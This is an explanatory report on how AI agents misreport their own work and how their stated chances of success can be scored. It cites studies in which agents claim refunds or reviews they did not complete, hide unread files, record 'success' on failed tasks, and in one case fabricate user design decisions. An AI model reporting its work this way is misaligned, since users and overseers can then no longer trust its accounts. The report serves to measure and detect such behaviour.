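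The table's shares cover only claims that somebody caught. A user can easily notice that a pull request still shows conflicts after the agent reports "Done", but may never find out that an explanation was wrong. Overstated success could therefore make up less than 69.3% of all unfaithful claims. The effort needed to fix problems is also known only where users noticed them. In 286 such cases, it averaged 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of the agent's response and execution time. The median time was 5.6 minutes, so a few long cases pull the average up.

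### How often it happens, and whether a program can catch it

The admitted claims can't show how common unfaithful reporting is, because all of them entered the collection as suspected problems. To estimate how common it is, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample of 500 SWE-chat sessions and took one report from each session that had a suitable one. After they removed reports that fell outside the study's scope or that they couldn't place, 435 remained. One researcher checked the reports against the earlier conversation and tool results, and another verified the labels.

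Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports, or 37.24%. Of these 162 reports, 62 contained one such claim, 43 two, and 57 three or more. With a sample of this size, the margin of sampling error is about 4.5 percentage points either way. The figure leaves out claims that the researchers couldn't decide or didn't extract, so a report whose only problem was undecidable counts among the 435 but not the 162. They present the figure as a description of the sampled reports, not as an estimate for coding agents in general. The developers in SWE-chat had chosen to log their sessions and were working in public repositories, and sessions whose results they abandoned may have left no log.

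Yang and colleagues then used the labelled reports to test an automatic checker, FaithDetector. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026. The checker receives a report and everything that preceded it, but nothing the user or the agent wrote afterwards. It uses the taxonomy as a guide to extract the claims, compare each one with the record, and return a judgement with the evidence. The baseline was the same model, given the same material and a one-line request to find any unfaithful claims.

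FaithDetector scored 93.06% on macro-F1, the main measure, and the baseline scored 80.42%. For each class of claim, faithful and unfaithful, F1 combines precision (the share of the checker's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the true cases that it finds). Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. The published rates imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims in the test were unfaithful. FaithDetector found 421 of them and wrongly flagged 42 faithful claims, while the baseline found 289 and wrongly flagged 78.

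About one claim in five was unfaithful, and these claims tended to occur in the same reports. The reports averaged nearly six claims each, so if the unfaithful ones had been scattered at random, we would expect well over half of the reports to contain at least one, but only 37% did. A reader who finds one unfaithful claim in a report therefore has good reason to check the others.

The detector's score may be somewhat too high. Yang and colleagues warn that their own labels could share errors with the detector, and those errors would be scored as successes. The comparison also doesn't show that the taxonomy caused the improvement, because FaithDetector also had a more structured procedure. And the detector missed 63 of 484 claims, which is too many for a team to accept a deployment report unread just because the detector found nothing wrong.

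### Reviews that leave files unopened

In real sessions, the scorer often has to work out what a complete job would have been. Smyth and colleagues avoided this by designing tasks whose required work is a known list of files. Their test suite, OverclaimBench, has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether a payments service is ready for release, a check of 240 mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on 519 documents from a software team's backlog. The tasks were long but feasible. Even the largest would fill only 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) among the eight proprietary models.

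Smyth and colleagues asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review, and gave it no reason to hide anything. Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks, leaving 1,140 runs. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set of files and recorded which lines an agent would need to see to find them.

A file counted as touched if the main agent or a subagent (a second agent that does part of the work) read one unique line from it. Even by this lenient test, the agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%).

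| Coverage and report | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 342 of 1,055 (32.4%) |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 367 of 478 (76.8%) |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 273 of 650 (42.0%) |
| Left files untouched and claimed a full review | 409 | 720 of 1,237 (58.2%) |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together, these groups make up 622 of the 774 incomplete runs, or 80.4%. The share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna.

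An explicit false claim is a sentence that the transcript contradicts. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full, when it had opened only one. A report can also mislead by omission, even if every sentence in it is true. GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service. This was true, but a model can compile a file without reading it, and the agent had never opened 85 of the modules. A reader would probably assume that it had reviewed them all.

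Checking each claim can't catch an omission like this, because every claim passes. The scorer also has to list what the user asked for and look for anything the agent neither did nor mentioned. Disclosing the omission wouldn't have been difficult. In another run on the proofs, Claude Opus 5 said it had read 74 of the 240 line by line and described 113 unread ones as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It missed one of the three planted errors, but the reader knew from its report where to look next.

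A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, used the agent's report and a list of the untouched files to sort the incomplete runs into admissions, omissions and false claims. When Smyth and colleagues repeated each judgement eight times, the model gave the same answer every time for 91% of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had claimed full coverage or only implied it, so the combined rate of 80.4% is more stable than the 52.8% for explicit false claims alone. This test doesn't show whether the judgements were correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

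Runs that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, while complete runs missed 32.4%. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise, so the main problem was unread files rather than the false claim itself. Agents that admitted their gaps missed even more defects, 76.8%. The false claim matters because it gives readers no reason to have someone else check.

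The complete runs still missed about a third of the defects, partly because the benchmark counts a review as complete if the agent touched every file, even if it didn't read every line. In 17.8% of these runs, the agent read less than half of the lines. GPT-5.6-sol claimed to have read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of their lines, and its review still counted as complete. A stricter test would have found more false claims. Agents also missed errors in text they had opened. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty proof to sign off, some runs restated the faulty step in its correct form and certified that they had checked every line. A log of opened files can't show that this claim is false, so a scorer who wants to check it needs planted errors or an independent review.

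### Claims of success on failed tasks

For a refund or a booking, whether the database changed matters more than what the agent read. Advani looked for false reports of success, like the airline agent's claim of a refund it hadn't made, in two existing benchmarks that check the final state automatically.

The first benchmark, tau2-bench, simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company. Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight families of models, of which 1,730 had failed, and sorted the failures by the wording of the agent's last message. Advani took words such as "successfully" or a stated refund as a sign of false success, and words such as "I cannot" or a transfer to a human as a sign of an honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases. Advani also read 200 of the failures and agreed with the automatic labels 91.5% of the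 time. Because the benchmark scores each task only as a whole, an agent that truthfully reports one completed step could count as a false success if the task failed at another.

The other benchmark, AppWorld, gives agents tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Here the agent records its own status in a database as "success" or "fail", so Advani didn't have to interpret any wording. Agents recorded a status in 1,879 failed runs, and in 1,425 of those (75.8%) the status was "success".

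All 1,879 of these runs had failed, so the figure means that when an agent failed and recorded a status, it usually recorded the wrong one. It doesn't mean that three-quarters of all reported successes were false, because that share also depends on how many runs succeeded. In tau2-bench, false successes were 35.6% of failures but only 6.2% of all runs. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of such claims were false. The 7% is the relevant figure for a customer who has just read "your refund has been processed", while somebody deciding whether an agent will report its failures needs the 35.6%.

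The AppWorld figure also depends on which runs Advani kept. He excluded two agent designs that always record "success" when they finish, since their status carries no information, and 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. The models, which included GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, were old by 2026 standards, so 75.8% is a poor guide to what current agents would do on the same tasks.

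Rates also varied widely within tau2-bench. Among failed runs, the share of false successes was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for a reasoning model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can also act on the system and check its state. Agents may make fewer false claims when somebody else can see the result, or the customer may catch the failure before the conversation ends. But only one domain has this setup, and it had just 15 false successes, so something else about the telecom tasks could equally explain the difference.

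Advani also tested automated ways of finding false successes. A simple classifier trained on the wording of tau2-bench runs caught 72% of the false successes when it could flag a tenth of the runs for human review. Advani also used language models as judges, but confident wording tended to sway them, and the best one caught 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on the shop. A team can use the classifier to choose which conversations to review first, but still has to check the database to find out whether the refund exists.

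### Why the published rates run from 0.1% to 80%

Transluce reports a much lower rate of misleading claims in real use. It looked for "overselling", where a reasonable user who read only the agent's messages would believe the work was better, more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from its own staff's use of coding agents. The "around 2%" in its summary therefore applies to SWE-chat, and the rate across both collections is about 1.1%.

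| Source | What counts | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 reports | 37.2% |
| Smyth and colleagues | A false claim of full review, or an unmentioned gap | 774 incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 54.6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Status "success" | 1,879 failed runs with a status | 75.8% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | A closing claim of success | 1,730 failed runs | 35.6% |
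| | The same | All 9,876 runs | 6.2% |
| Transluce, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 4,788 sessions | 1.8% |
| Transluce, own sessions | Severe overselling | 3,627 sessions | 0.1% |

Yang and colleagues and Transluce both used SWE-chat, but their rates differ by a factor of about twenty. Most of the gap is probably because Transluce counts only more serious cases. Yang and colleagues count any claim that the record contradicts or fails to support, including a wrong total. Transluce counts only cases that were flagrant, such as persistent or fabricated claims, or that had serious consequences, such as untested code going into live use.

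The link in the sidebar counts as overselling under Transluce's rules, but not as severe, because the user could check it at a glance. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about design decisions, but its question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up a decision for each one and saved them all in a file for other agents to follow. Transluce told its judging model to treat a case as not severe when the evidence was unclear, and had a second model argue against every severe verdict. This keeps false alarms down, but the 1.8% may leave out some severe cases as a result.

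The unit of counting also changes the result. In Yang and colleagues' sample, about 21% of claims were unfaithful, but 37% of reports contained at least one unfaithful claim. The share would probably be even higher for whole sessions with several reports each. Transluce counted by session and still got a much lower figure, so the choice of unit can't explain the difference.

Smyth and colleagues chose long reviews with scattered evidence partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. An agent has many more chances to stop early when it has to open 519 documents than when it has to change a line of text. The study's rates are therefore useful to someone about to delegate a large review, but would be far too high as a forecast for everyday edits.

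The choice of denominator can reverse a conclusion. In a further experiment with six models, Smyth and colleagues required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600. Requiring delegation raised the share of incomplete reviews that misled the reader from 80.7% to 93.8%, but it reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195. As a share of all runs, misleading reviews therefore fell from 46% (276) to 30.5% (183). A user is less likely to get a misleading report when the agent delegates, but should be more suspicious of any review that turns out to be incomplete.

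AI companies have started to publish their own measures in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and known problems. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. These measures may not be comparable. A rate of false completion claims could be a share of failed tasks or of all tasks, and the two can differ as widely as Advani's 35.6% and 6.2%. A rate for coding traffic also depends on how often that traffic includes work the agent couldn't finish. Smyth and colleagues found that the GPT-5.6 models misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews, but the same models could still have a very low rate in traffic that consists mostly of small, successful edits.

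Anthropic's card for Opus 5 also reports that the model can pass on claims from subagents without verifying them. If a subagent reports that all tests pass and the main agent repeats this to the user, the main agent's record contains a message that seems to support the claim. A scorer has to open the subagent's transcript to see whether the subagent ran the tests.

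## Scoring stated probabilities

To score stated probabilities, we need a rule that turns each probability and its outcome into a number we can average over many claims.

### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an agent states a 0.9 probability that a fix will hold, it scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the fix holds and 0.9² = 0.81 if it fails. An agent that always states 0.5 scores 0.25.

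Brier proposed the score for weather forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds the squared error for "rain" to the squared error for "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the figure most people report today. Scores from different sources can be compared directly only if they use the same version.

Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by stating something they didn't believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster can't expect to do better than by stating their true belief, and strictly proper if every other statement has a worse expected score. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof is short. Suppose an agent believes that a fix will hold with probability q, but states p. It expects to lose (1 − p)²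 with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q, so its expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The agent's statement has no effect on q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. For example, an agent that believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.21 if it says 0.7, and 0.25 if it says 0.9. The proof assumes that the statement doesn't affect the event. An agent that gave a fix a 10% chance of working could lower its loss by breaking the fix, if it were able to.

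Some reasonable-looking rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead of the squared one, an agent that believes 0.7 would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 0.7 and only 0.30 by saying 1. The agent would therefore expect to do best by claiming certainty about everything it thought more likely than not.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the agent gave to what actually happened, so lower is again better. (Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards and use the opposite sign.) It punishes confident mistakes much more heavily:

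| Stated chance, for a fix that fails | Brier loss | Logarithmic loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

Under the logarithmic score, one failed claim at 100% gives an agent an infinite average penalty, however good its other claims are. A scorer could count 100% as 99.5%, but should choose this limit before seeing the outcomes, because it determines the penalty for such a failure. The Brier score avoids infinite penalties, but it barely distinguishes 99% from 99.9%, which matters when the claim is about a very small risk.

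### Ten fixes and two agents

Suppose two agents estimate the probability that each of the same ten fixes will hold, and six do. Agent A gives every fix 0.9. Agent B gives 0.9 to five fixes, all of which hold, and 0.3 to the other five, one of which holds.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A | (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33 | 0.98 |
| Agent B | (5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09) / 10 = 0.09 | 0.32 |
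| Always says 0.6 | (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24 | 0.67 |

The last row is the baseline, the score from stating the base rate for every fix. Agent B does much better than this, but Agent A does worse, so a user would be better off ignoring Agent A's numbers and using the base rate.

The baseline uses hindsight, since nobody knew beforehand that exactly six fixes would hold, but this often makes little difference. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. On today's scale, a forecaster who always said 30% would score 0.21, and one who always said 20%, based on an older record, would score 0.22.

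The choice of baseline can matter much more when the cases differ in obvious ways. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, argues that the overall base rate is often a poor reference, and that a forecast should be compared with whatever forecast people would use without it. Suppose the five fixes that Agent B rated at 0.9 were for spelling errors and the other five were for race conditions. If the team's past records show that 95% of spelling fixes hold and 20% of race-condition fixes do, anyone who used these rates as forecasts would score 0.08, slightly better than Agent B. The team would then learn nothing from the agent's numbers that it couldn't have learned from the type of bug.

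Scores from different sets of tasks are hard to compare because their baselines differ. If 95% of an agent's fixes hold, the baseline of always saying 0.95 scores 0.0475. An agent that scores 0.05 on those fixes does slightly worse than the baseline, although 0.05 looks better than Agent B's 0.09. A common remedy is the skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the agent's score to the baseline's. It is 0.625 for Agent B and −0.375 for Agent A. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper, even when the underlying score is proper. However, Murphy showed that for the Brier skill score, the gain from misstating one's beliefs becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

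### Splitting the score into three parts

Agent A's bad score could come from numbers that are too high or from a failure to tell good fixes from bad ones. In 1973 Murphy showed how to separate these. The scorer groups the claims by stated probability and finds the share of each group that came true. Then

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its claims that came true. Despite the name, a lower value is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the overall base rate. Both averages weight each group by its number of claims. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

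| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| Agent B | ½(0.9 − 1)² + ½(0.3 − 0.2)² = 0.01 | ½(1 − 0.6)² + ½(0.2 − 0.6)² = 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The split follows from the same algebra as the proof above. If a group of predictions has stated probability P and a share o of them came true, the group's average loss is (P − o)² + o(1 − o). Averaging the first term over the groups gives reliability, and averaging the second gives uncertainty minus resolution.

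Siegert shows that each part is also a difference between two scores. Reliability is how much the score would improve if we replaced each stated probability with the share that actually came true. Reading Agent A's "0.9" as 0.6 lowers its score from 0.33 to 0.24. Reading Agent B's "0.9" as 1 and its "0.3" as 0.2 lowers its score only from 0.09 to 0.08. Resolution is how far the corrected forecasts beat the baseline. Agent A's corrected forecasts don't beat it at all, so correcting its numbers wouldn't help anyone decide which fixes to inspect. Uncertainty is the baseline's score, which depends on the mix of tasks, not the agent.

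Resolution ignores direction, as *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out. An agent that gave a probability of 0 to all six fixes that held and 1 to all four that failed would have the highest possible resolution, 0.24, and anyone who knew to reverse its probabilities could predict every outcome. Its reliability term and Brier score would both be 1.

If an agent gives a different probability for each of ten claims, such as 0.81 and 0.82, grouping the claims by probability puts one claim in each group, and the share that came true is always 0 or 1. Resolution is then 0.24 whatever the agent knows. Putting similar probabilities into wider bins avoids this, but the three parts may no longer add up to the Brier score. *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe) shows that the sum needs two more terms for the variation inside each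 bin. In the paper's example of sea temperature forecasts, leaving these terms out overstated the Brier score by up to 25% when there were few bins. The simplest solution is to ask agents for probabilities in steps of ten percentage points, so that many claims share each value.

### Two popular measures, and how each can mislead

Papers on language models often report calibration and discrimination separately. The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The scorer sorts the claims into bins by stated probability and, for each bin, takes the absolute difference between the average stated probability and the share of claims that came true. ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of claims in each bin. Agent A's ECE is 0.3 and Agent B's is 0.1.

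Forecasts can have an ECE of zero without being useful. An agent whose claims hold 60% of the time gets an ECE of zero by always saying 0.6. ECE also depends on how the claims are binned. Putting all of Agent B's claims into one bin lowers its ECE from 0.1 to zero, because its average stated probability and the share of its claims that held are both 0.6.

In small samples, ECE tends to make well-calibrated agents look worse than they are. Suppose the fixes an agent rates at 70% hold 70% of the time. In a sample of ten such fixes, there is only about a 27% chance that exactly seven will hold, and the gap between the stated and observed rates will average about 11 points. With 1,000 claims in the bin, the average gap would be about one point. Because ECE uses absolute gaps, a gap in one bin can't cancel an opposite gap in another.

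Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied this bias by simulating models whose true calibration they knew. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. It was smaller when each bin held the same number of claims than when each covered an equal range of probabilities. Equal ranges work badly when most stated probabilities are high, because nearly all the claims land in the top bin. In a further simulation, even their best method needed more than 10,000 samples to detect an error of 2 percentage points, and with fewer than 500 samples it could reliably detect only errors above 10 points. *V-ECE* (2026) instead learns a correction from some of the data and measures how much it improves the forecasts on the rest. This prevents noise from inflating the estimated error, though a poor correction can make the estimate too low.

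The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible cut-off, the curve shows the share of successes and the share of failures that received a probability above it. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Agent A gives every fix the same number, so its AUROC is 0.5. The ten fixes form 24 pairs of one success and one failure. Agent B ranks 20 of these correctly and ties on four, so its AUROC is 22/24, or about 0.92.

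AUROC depends only on the order of the stated probabilities. If Agent B had given 99% wherever it gave 90%, and 98% wherever it gave 30%, its AUROC would still be 0.92, but its Brier score would be 0.38. A team that accepted every fix rated above 95% would then have accepted all four failures.

### Recalibrating on past outcomes

If an agent's numbers are consistently too high, a team can learn a correction from its record. Platt scaling is a common way to do this. It converts each stated probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and then fits a logistic regression to past outcomes:

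corrected log-odds = a × stated log-odds + b.

Here, *a* stretches or shrinks the agent's numbers, and *b* moves them all up or down. For Agent A, *a* = 1 and *b* = −1.79 would work. This divides the odds by six, so 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1, becomes 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The same correction would turn 99% into 94% and 70% into 28%, but Agent A has never stated those numbers, so we can't use its record to check those corrections.

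Temperature scaling is a simpler method. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that it was often the most effective method for neural networks that classify inputs, but it is less suitable for agents that are badly overconfident about their own success. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with b fixed at zero, so 50% always stays at 50% and higher numbers always stay above it. If an agent says 73% for patches that work 35% of the time, no temperature can lower that 73% to 35%.

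Neither method changes the order of the claims as long as a is positive, so AUROC stays the same. Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates for finished patches, which lowered their ECE from 0.42 to 0.01. But the AUROC was still 0.58, so the corrected estimates remained a poor guide to which patches worked. An ECE of 0.01 also seems too low to expect on new tasks. With 100 tasks and a true success rate of 35%, chance typically moves the observed rate by four or five points. Such a low ECE would be easier to explain if the correction was fitted and tested on the same tasks.

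The safest test is to fit the correction on older claims and score it on newer ones, which also helps show when the correction has gone out of date. Suppose a team reads Agent A's "90%" as 60%, then switches to a new model whose 90% claims come true 90% of the time. The old correction would double the expected Brier loss on those claims, from 0.09 to 0.18. If the tasks get harder instead and only 30% of fixes hold, the corrected figure of 60% is still twice the actual rate. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites an earlier comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the data changed. A team therefore needs fresh outcomes whenever the model or the type of task changes. Until it has enough of them, it should go back to the uncorrected numbers or to a cautious base rate.

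### How many claims are enough

With six successes in ten, a 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 31% to 83%. Agent A's 90% lies outside this interval, so even ten fixes are good evidence that it is overconfident. There is also some evidence that Agent B can tell good fixes from bad ones. If it had assigned its five high numbers at random, the chance that all five went to fixes that held would have been 1 in 42. But the ten fixes give little evidence about whether its "90%" should be 80% or 95%, since five successes out of five would be unsurprising in either case.

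The bootstrap is a common way to find an interval around a whole score. The scorer draws ten claims at random from the original ten, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The interval is about 0.03 to 0.19 for Agent B's Brier score and about 0.09 to 0.57 for Agent A's. When two agents forecast the same fixes, it's better to find the interval for the difference between their scores. Here the difference is 0.24, with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.50, so ten fixes aren't quite enough to show that Agent B is better.

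These intervals may still be too narrow. None of Agent B's 90% claims failed, so no bootstrap sample can include such a failure, although more fixes would probably produce one. For fewer than a few hundred data points, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual shortcut of assuming that the average score follows a bell curve.

Claims from the same task or codebase cause a more serious problem. If an agent misunderstands how a codebase stores dates, all ten of its date fixes may fail together, which provides much less evidence than ten unrelated failures. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a formula for this from survey sampling. If each group contains m claims and the correlation between claims in the same group is ρ, the variance of the average grows by a factor of 1 + ρ(m − 1). For 100 claims from ten codebases, with ten claims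 each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so they carry about as much information as 27 independent claims. If the correlation were 1, they would carry as much as ten.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate this dependence from the data. For each codebase, the calculation adds up the deviations from the overall average and then squares the sum, so failures that occur together widen the interval. The intervals tend to be too narrow when there are few groups, and *GYROval* gives about 50 as the usual minimum. A team with 1,000 claims from eight codebases therefore can't rely on the method. It would learn more about how the agent performs elsewhere by adding new codebases than by collecting more claims from the same eight.

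### What a published score should state

A Brier score of 0.33 means little by itself. At a minimum, whoever publishes a score should also give the number of claims, the base rate, the baseline score, a measure of calibration, a measure of discrimination, and intervals. For the ten fixes, with 95% intervals in brackets, this would be:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 10 |
| Base rate | 60% (31% to 83%) | 60% (31% to 83%) |
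| Brier score | 0.33 (0.09 to 0.57) | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.19) |
| Baseline score | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Calibration | Said 90%: 6 of 10 held (31% to 83%) | Said 90%: 5 of 5 held (57% to 100%). Said 30%: 1 of 5 held (4% to 62%) |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.75 to 1.00) |

With so few claims, the counts for each stated probability are more informative than an ECE because they show how little evidence is behind each one. The intervals assume the ten fixes are independent, so the publisher should also state how many tasks and codebases they came from.

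The baseline score is the easiest item to leave out, but a reader can calculate it from the base rate. Kaddour and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.40 for GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates on finished patches, of which 35% worked. Estimating 35% for every patch would have given a better (lower) score of 0.35 × 0.65, or about 0.23.

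## When and how to ask an agent for its chance of success

An agent's stated chance of success depends on the timing and wording of the question and on which model answers. Kaddour and colleagues varied these on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. Separate instances of the same models estimated the chance of success, with access to the code but not to the test results.

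| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that worked | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| After the work, neutral question | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to find faults | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before / after / fault-finding | 0.62 / 0.58 / 0.55 | 0.53 / 0.51 / 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.55 / 0.64 |
| ECE before / after / fault-finding | 0.35 / 0.42 / 0.30 | 0.77 / 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.38 / 0.37 / 0.24 |

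Every average estimate is far too high. Faulty tests that fail working patches could exaggerate the gap, but it would take a great many of them to explain all of it. The Brier scores for the nine combinations range from 0.26 to 0.77. Using each model's success rate as the estimate for every task would have scored between 0.17 and 0.23, so anyone who knew those rates would have done better to use them instead of the models' estimates.

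### Before the work

Asking for an estimate before the work starts can avoid a failed attempt. Advance estimates also seem to rank tasks at least as well as later ones, but their AUROC was only 0.02 to 0.09 higher than that of the neutral question asked after the work, and the intervals are wide. For Claude, they run from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues think the difference arises because a plausible-looking patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. Gemini's advance estimates averaged 99%, which left almost no room to rank tasks.

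Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. They told the models not to solve the problem yet and warned that a wrong prediction could lead to a serious mistake. Every model was overconfident, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they wouldn't. More capable models generally weren't better at this, except in the Claude family, where they also appeared to be less overconfident.

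The researchers had to switch off the models' hidden reasoning for this test. Otherwise a model could have solved the whole problem before giving its estimate, which would then no longer have been a prediction. The same problem arises when anyone asks a reasoning model for an advance estimate on a short task. It matters less on a long task, because the model can't finish the work in its hidden reasoning.

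In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) tested newer models on command-line tasks for agents, such as configuring a server. They gave each model only the task's text, asked five times for its probability of success, and averaged the answers. They then ran up to 32 attempts at each task so they could compare the forecast with a success rate instead of a single outcome.

| Model | Overconfidence on TBLite | Overconfidence on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
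|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (744 billion parameters) | 13 points | 15 points |
| Tmax-9B (9 billion) | 22 points | 24 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion) | 38 points | 41 points |

All three models gave lower estimates on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the harder benchmark, but their success rates fell by more than their estimates did. GLM-5.2's Brier score on TBLite was 0.21, far better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40. However, GLM-5.2 solved about 73% of attempts there, and it would have scored slightly better, 0.20, by stating 73% every time.

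The repeated attempts also show errors on individual tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both estimated an 88% chance of success on a token authentication task. GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts (81%), while Qwen3.5-9B never did. On another task, Qwen3.5-9B estimated an 18% chance and succeeded once in 32 attempts, so its estimates reflect difficulty at least somewhat.

### While the work is under way

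If an agent's confidence fell when a run was going wrong, a team could stop the run early or call in a person. Kaddour and colleagues asked agents for their chance of success after 25%, 50% and 75% of their steps. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, which left Claude 10 points underconfident. GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%.

Confidence fell about as much on the tasks that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop doesn't show that agents recognise when they are in trouble. Claude's fell slightly more on the successes, by 46 points against 38 on the failures. A team that stopped the Claude runs with the steepest drops would therefore have tended to stop the wrong ones. Only Gemini's ranking improved during the run, from an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.64. These checkpoints are also hard to use in practice, because nobody knows a run is half finished until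 it has ended.

Barkan and colleagues found that confidence moved in the opposite direction in some models. They ran ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which is related to SWE-bench Pro but easier, and asked for an estimate after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made them better at ranking solved tasks above failed ones. Their confidence then rose gradually on the failed tasks too, and their ranking ended up worse than at the start. Most of the OpenAI models got modestly better at ranking as they progressed.

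The two studies used different models and tasks, but how they asked the question may also explain part of the disagreement. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent that was doing the work. Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate instance to evaluate the run so far, and told it to consider whether the agent had found the root cause and whether there were signs of confusion. An observer told to look for confusion will probably find some in any long debugging session, even a successful one.

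The tools an agent uses may also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a search tool for factual questions and a Python interpreter for mathematics. They looked at questions that the model got wrong without the tool, with it, and again after training to use it. On one set of factual questions, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 88% without search to 95% after training. On a set of competition mathematics problems, it fell from 97% without the interpreter to 87% after training. Their explanation is that search returns noisy text that can seem to support a wrong answer, while running code gives definite feedback.

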